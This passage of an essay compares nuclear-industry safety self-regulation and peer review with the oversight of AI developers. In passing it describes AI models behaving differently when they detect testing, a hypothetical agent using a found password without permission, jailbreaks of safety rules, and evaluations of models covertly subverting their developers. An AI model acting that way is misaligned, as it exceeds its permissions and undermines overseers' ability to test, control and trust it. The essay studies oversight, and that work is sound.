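The plant's own checks failed as well. Its quality auditors praised the cleaning of the vessel head during the 2000 refuelling shutdown as thorough. The NRC task force found that they had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, the work or the videotapes. Someone had removed the cleaning equipment after a day without consulting the engineer in charge, and some managers knew that acid remained on the head.

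The plant showed several of INSAG's signs of complacency. In 2000 it disbanded its independent safety engineering group and gave the work to the quality department. Mainly because of cost, it had put off for about a decade a change to the structure above the reactor head that would have made inspection easier. The number of engineers fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. The outcome resembled INSAG's fifth stage. Managers were replaced, a special panel was set up to oversee the plant, and the shutdown and restart had cost about $640 million by March 2004.

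Neither GAO nor the NRC fitted this history to the stages, and such a fit is easy to make in hindsight. At the time, the faulty valve was an innocent explanation for the leak, and the plant produced several hundred problem reports a month. But the case supports INSAG's advice to follow trends and use detailed local indicators. The leak rate never reached the limit, but a simple graph of cooler cleanings would have shown that something had changed. Someone also had to consider the signs together. The task force concluded that each sign revealed little about the vessel head by itself, and that the NRC had never assessed them as a whole.

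### Does safety culture predict performance?

INSAG recommended surveys of staff attitudes as a supplement to numerical indicators. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested whether the results of such surveys are related to plant performance. They analysed 2010 survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear sites and compared each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

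Sites with better scores tended to have fewer unplanned scrams. The correlation was −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 in the following one, so the score accounted for about 14% and 7% of the variation in scrams between sites. The overall score was significantly related to 6 of the 11 performance measures in 2010 and 7 in 2011, but not to the rate of industrial accidents, one of WANO's ten indicators, in either year.

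A survey can add some information about a plant, but far too little to predict its performance. Morrow and colleagues surveyed staff only once, so they draw no conclusion about causes. A poor culture may lead to scrams, or a year of scrams may lower people's opinion of their plant. The choice of questions also matters. Nearly everyone agreed strongly that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, so answers about personal responsibility differed little between good and bad sites.

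### Risk indicators for AI models

Most of INSAG's indicators describe how well an organisation runs its plant. For AI developers, Campos and colleagues start instead with the hazard. They set a threshold for a key risk indicator, usually a model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. When the indicator crosses that threshold, a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, must reach a set level.

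In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. A model that reaches this score could help attackers considerably, so the developer must protect it from theft to a specified security level. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet link test scores to damage in this way with much confidence.

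A rising Cybench score shows that the model has become more capable, but doesn't show whether the company has become careless. Control indicators are closer to INSAG's purpose. For example, a developer could count how many times a month users trick a deployed model into ignoring its safety rules. But a company could meet every threshold while its arrangements deteriorated, as happened at Davis-Besse. To notice that, a developer would need something like INSAG's departmental indicators, perhaps the number of overdue security fixes or how often managers let a team skip a safety test to meet a release date.

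Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which weakens test scores as indicators because a model may behave differently in real use.

### Reporting AI incidents and near misses

Evidence from real use could partly make up for the weakness of tests. Campos and colleagues want developers to monitor deployed models for signs of actual harm, and to report incidents to a regulator or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. They consider this vital because AI risks change quickly and errors can easily stay hidden. They also want staff to be able to report problems anonymously.

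There is no generally agreed definition of an AI incident, and near misses are even harder to define. A nuclear plant has written limits, so its staff can usually tell when they have exceeded one. Suppose an AI agent working on a company's software finds a password and uses it without permission, but does no damage. One developer might record a near miss, another a software bug, and a third nothing. If the first reported 200 near misses in a year and the third reported none, the first might well be the safer company.

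Developers could start tracking incidents before they agree on a shared definition. A company that keeps its own definition fixed can follow its trend over time, even if it cannot compare itself with others. It would also need to record how much its models were used, because twice as many incidents from ten times as much use would be an improvement.

### The staff warnings of 2026

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI gave public warnings in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety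 reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

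Public reports are not enough to place these companies in INSAG's table. The stages depend on whether people inside the company investigate bad news, whether managers cancel improvements, and whether auditors are afraid to speak. Open disagreement may mean that managers have ignored their staff for months, or that staff feel free to object. At INSAG's fourth stage, the people responsible for oversight often say nothing, so a company without public critics could be in a worse state than one with them.

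However, the US survey gives a reason not to dismiss the warnings. Sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more complaints to the regulator, in the same year and the next. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people may take concerns outside the company when they lose confidence in its internal process. The same could be true of staff who go to the press, but a few resignations and anonymous remarks do not show how common that loss of confidence is.

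The companies' replies are equally hard to interpret. A company in denial would reject the criticism outright, and neither did, but a company can make a statement to a journalist without changing how it works. Stronger evidence would be a list of the concerns staff raised, with the date of each, what the company did about it, and whether the problem came back.

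## Independent audit, peer review and the regulator

A company that keeps a list of its staff's concerns still needs someone to check that it has dealt with them. If only the managers responsible for the work judge it, they can easily persuade themselves that a problem is resolved. The IAEA's INSAG-13 therefore adds several layers of checking, both inside and outside the operating organisation.

### Internal audits and visiting teams

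INSAG wanted large operating organisations to have internal units that monitor nuclear safety independently of the managers who run the plants. Internal reviewers should check whether the written procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them. They should also compare the company's arrangements with best practice elsewhere, assess its safety culture, and check whether the safety case remains valid as the plant ages.

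Outsiders then carry out peer reviews. The IAEA sends Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs), WANO runs its own reviews, and a utility can also bring in reviewers from its other sites or from another company.

INSAG's annex gives examples of what such visitors notice. At one plant, an OSART found that operators silenced alarms and then left them flashing for long periods, including some on a fire system panel. The control room for radioactive waste had more than 50 alarms lit, and the team suspected that operators had stopped responding because there were so many. In 1997, another team found that most of a plant's lecture material dated from 1978 to 1984 and left out later changes to equipment and procedures. These discoveries did not require special expertise, but people who work under fifty lit alarms every day get used to them, while visitors have not.

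The teams review much more than the control room. An IAEA review for the Netherlands covered areas from maintenance and chemistry to safety culture and corporate functions. The reviewers also had to judge whether the actions taken were appropriate and how much progress those actions had achieved.

### Following a finding until it is fixed

INSAG expected a company to set a deadline for each correction and monitor progress towards it. The leaking oil cooler described earlier shows why good advice is not enough. The plant ignored its neighbour's advice, for reasons INSAG does not explain, and the neighbour could not make it adopt the solution.

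One remedy would be to treat every lesson from outside like an audit finding. A named manager would have to act on it or write down why not, and the independent unit would read the reasons given for not acting.

An AI developer could set up a similar unit that reports to the board instead of the head of research. If the unit found that the company's monitoring software covered only half of the AI agents working on internal projects, it would keep that finding open until it had checked the other half itself, whatever the engineering team reported.

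INSAG also asked whether a company corrects its failings before a regulator or other outside body complains. This is a good practical test of self-regulation, since a company that acts only after a complaint relies on others to find its failings.

### What the regulator does, and what it leaves alone

The regulator checks that an operating organisation corrects itself by monitoring the plant's performance and its safety management system, and acts if either gets worse. It needs technical competence and open communication with the operator to do this. But it should not control safety management inside the company or prescribe the system's form in detail.

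INSAG reasoned that too much control by the regulator would weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. If a regulator dictated how to organise every maintenance job, managers might start to think their duty was to satisfy the regulator. They would then have less reason to look for hazards the rules didn't cover.

A regulator that relies on the operator's checks may repeat their mistakes. At Davis-Besse, the plant's auditors praised a cleaning job they had not inspected, and the NRC kept rating the plant green. INSAG's insistence on competence partly guards against this, but INSAG-13 does not specify how much a regulator should inspect for itself.

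The NRC now faces that question. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that it plans to reduce inspections at power plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. He may be right about the industry, but the simulated decline described earlier also began when the regulator came to trust the operator.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

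Nieh credits much of the industry's record to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities created it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to police safety at their own plants. Membership is voluntary, yet every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors data from the plants continuously, visits them periodically, and passes on the best practices it finds. Nieh calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC relies on INPO for part of its oversight of training.

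Utilities accept the intrusion mainly because one company's accident can damage all of them. After the Fukushima accident, Germany phased out nuclear power. Safety also saves them money. INPO puts the cost of recovering from even a simple scram at roughly $10 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

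INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the other reforms that followed Three Mile Island. INPO had existed for more than twenty years when FirstEnergy found the hole at Davis-Besse, so a serious failure can happen even with demanding peer review.

Reactor start-ups have been slower to join. Only one of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's supplier programme in April 2026. Oklo, which has support from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small commercial reactors.

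The start-ups have a reasonable technical point, because INPO's methods were developed around large conventional reactors. But an accident at a competitor's plant could ruin a start-up at least as easily as an established utility. Their hesitation suggests that a shared danger does not make companies cooperate unless they also see some benefit or face outside pressure.

### Reviewing an AI company, not just its models

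External testers of AI used to concentrate on finished models, often shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external testers should work inside the developer instead. It points out that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment. Testing the model alone can miss these procedures, just as a thorough inspection of a reactor can miss whether its operators answer alarms.

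METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried a broader kind of review in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. METR's position resembles INPO's, because a reviewer of four competitors can see where one does better than another. However, METR's staff do not run an AI company, whereas a nuclear peer reviewer may have spent years doing the job under review.

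### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. The company cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

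Two sets of reviews show what difference deeper access makes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted anything, though it redacted nothing.

In November, METR published a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

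METR therefore learned more from its greater access, but Anthropic also had more information to withhold. Readers can see what METR concluded but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR still published an uncomfortable finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

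### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced agreements with four assessors. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
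| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer's aims, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture bad behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | One report; OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
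| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Models and records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's confidentiality terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, likewise says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and each request for more access, though Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI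 refused.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also prevent Apollo from publishing the kind of evidence that a nuclear review team gets by talking to operators. However, Apollo is allowed to disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

One of Transluce's terms is closer to INSAG's thinking, as it gives the unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People with authority over the company will then know what Transluce found, even if the public does not. But the published terms set no deadline for OpenAI to correct the problems and include no return visit to check, although the two sides intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns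 that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### Are the assessors independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

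Payment is less of a problem. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access to, and free use of, their models. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either.

INPO would not count as independent by an accountant's standard, because the utilities it reviews created it. Peer review depends on people who know the industry well, and they will usually have friends in it. This is tolerable in nuclear power because a regulator with legal powers backs up the reviewers. Gyges's point about authority is therefore more serious than his point about friendships. A utility that stopped INPO's reviews would still have to deal with the NRC, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and lose mainly its reputation for openness.

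Publicity matters more for an AI assessor than for INPO. INPO does not publish its evaluations of individual plants and does not need to, because its members and the regulator put pressure on weak plants. An AI assessor's influence on a company comes mainly from what it can tell the public, so every redaction weakens that influence.

### What the law requires of AI developers

Developers are beginning to face some legal pressure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter comes closest to INSAG's layers. A developer that signs it agrees to divide responsibility for managing risk, overseeing that work, and assuring that it is adequate, with support from an internal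 audit function or an equivalent. The developer also agrees, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate its models.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they govern its use and how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns and monthly updates to anyone who raises one, which INSAG would have recognised as a way to keep findings from being forgotten.

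New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it has much in common with California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. At the national level, American developers have made promises instead. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

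Like INSAG, these rules favour letting a company design its own system. But INSAG assumed that a competent regulator would then check whether the system worked. A nuclear operator needs a licence and has government inspectors on its premises. California's emergency office receives reports from AI developers, but that does not give it the expertise or the power to inspect a training run.

### Do AI developers suffer from each other's accidents?

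Nuclear self-regulation depends on two conditions that AI may not meet. There has to be a regulator that can notice when self-regulation fails, and each operator has to lose enough from other operators' accidents to want to prevent them. The laws above only begin to meet the first condition.

AI developers meet the second condition only in part. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them, and the public might not distinguish between a careful developer and a careless one. But a smaller failure could send customers to a rival. When INPO began, most American utilities had local monopolies, so a plant that helped its neighbour to run better did not lose customers to it, whereas frontier developers compete directly. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help other developers, which shows how competition can obstruct the sharing on which INPO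 depends.

RAND, an American research institute, also questions whether self-regulation of AI security is adequate, given competitive pressure. After examining seven American compliance regimes, including the nuclear industry's, it warns that overly strict rules could hold back innovation and burden small firms.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and argue that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function by using companies' own expertise and resources. They address their recommendations to both national regulators and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, so its history supports addressing both but is weaker evidence of what an industry body could do alone.

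### Liability and insurance

Governments could also create a shared interest in safety where the market does not. The US Price-Anderson Act did this for nuclear power. It requires operators to buy as much private insurance as is available. If the cost of an accident exceeds that cover, every licensed operator has to contribute, so each has a financial stake in how the others run their plants. Insurers also refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, so a company that ignores INPO may be refused cover or charged more.

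A similar rule for AI might require each of six developers to pay up to $1 billion if any of them caused a catastrophe. Each would then have a good reason to ask whether the others had skipped safety tests, and to support an inspection body that could find out. They might also be more willing to share what they learn from near misses.

But insurers would struggle to set the premiums. Nuclear insurers can draw on known plant designs and decades of operating records, while Touzet and colleagues found that published AI risk estimates seldom include figures for the likelihood or severity of harm. Insurers could start by charging less to developers that admit outside assessors and correct what they find, which would at least reward behaviour insurers can verify. But no premium could cover the worst outcomes that AI researchers fear, because the damage would exceed what all the companies together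 could pay. For those risks, a regulator would need the power to stop the work beforehand.
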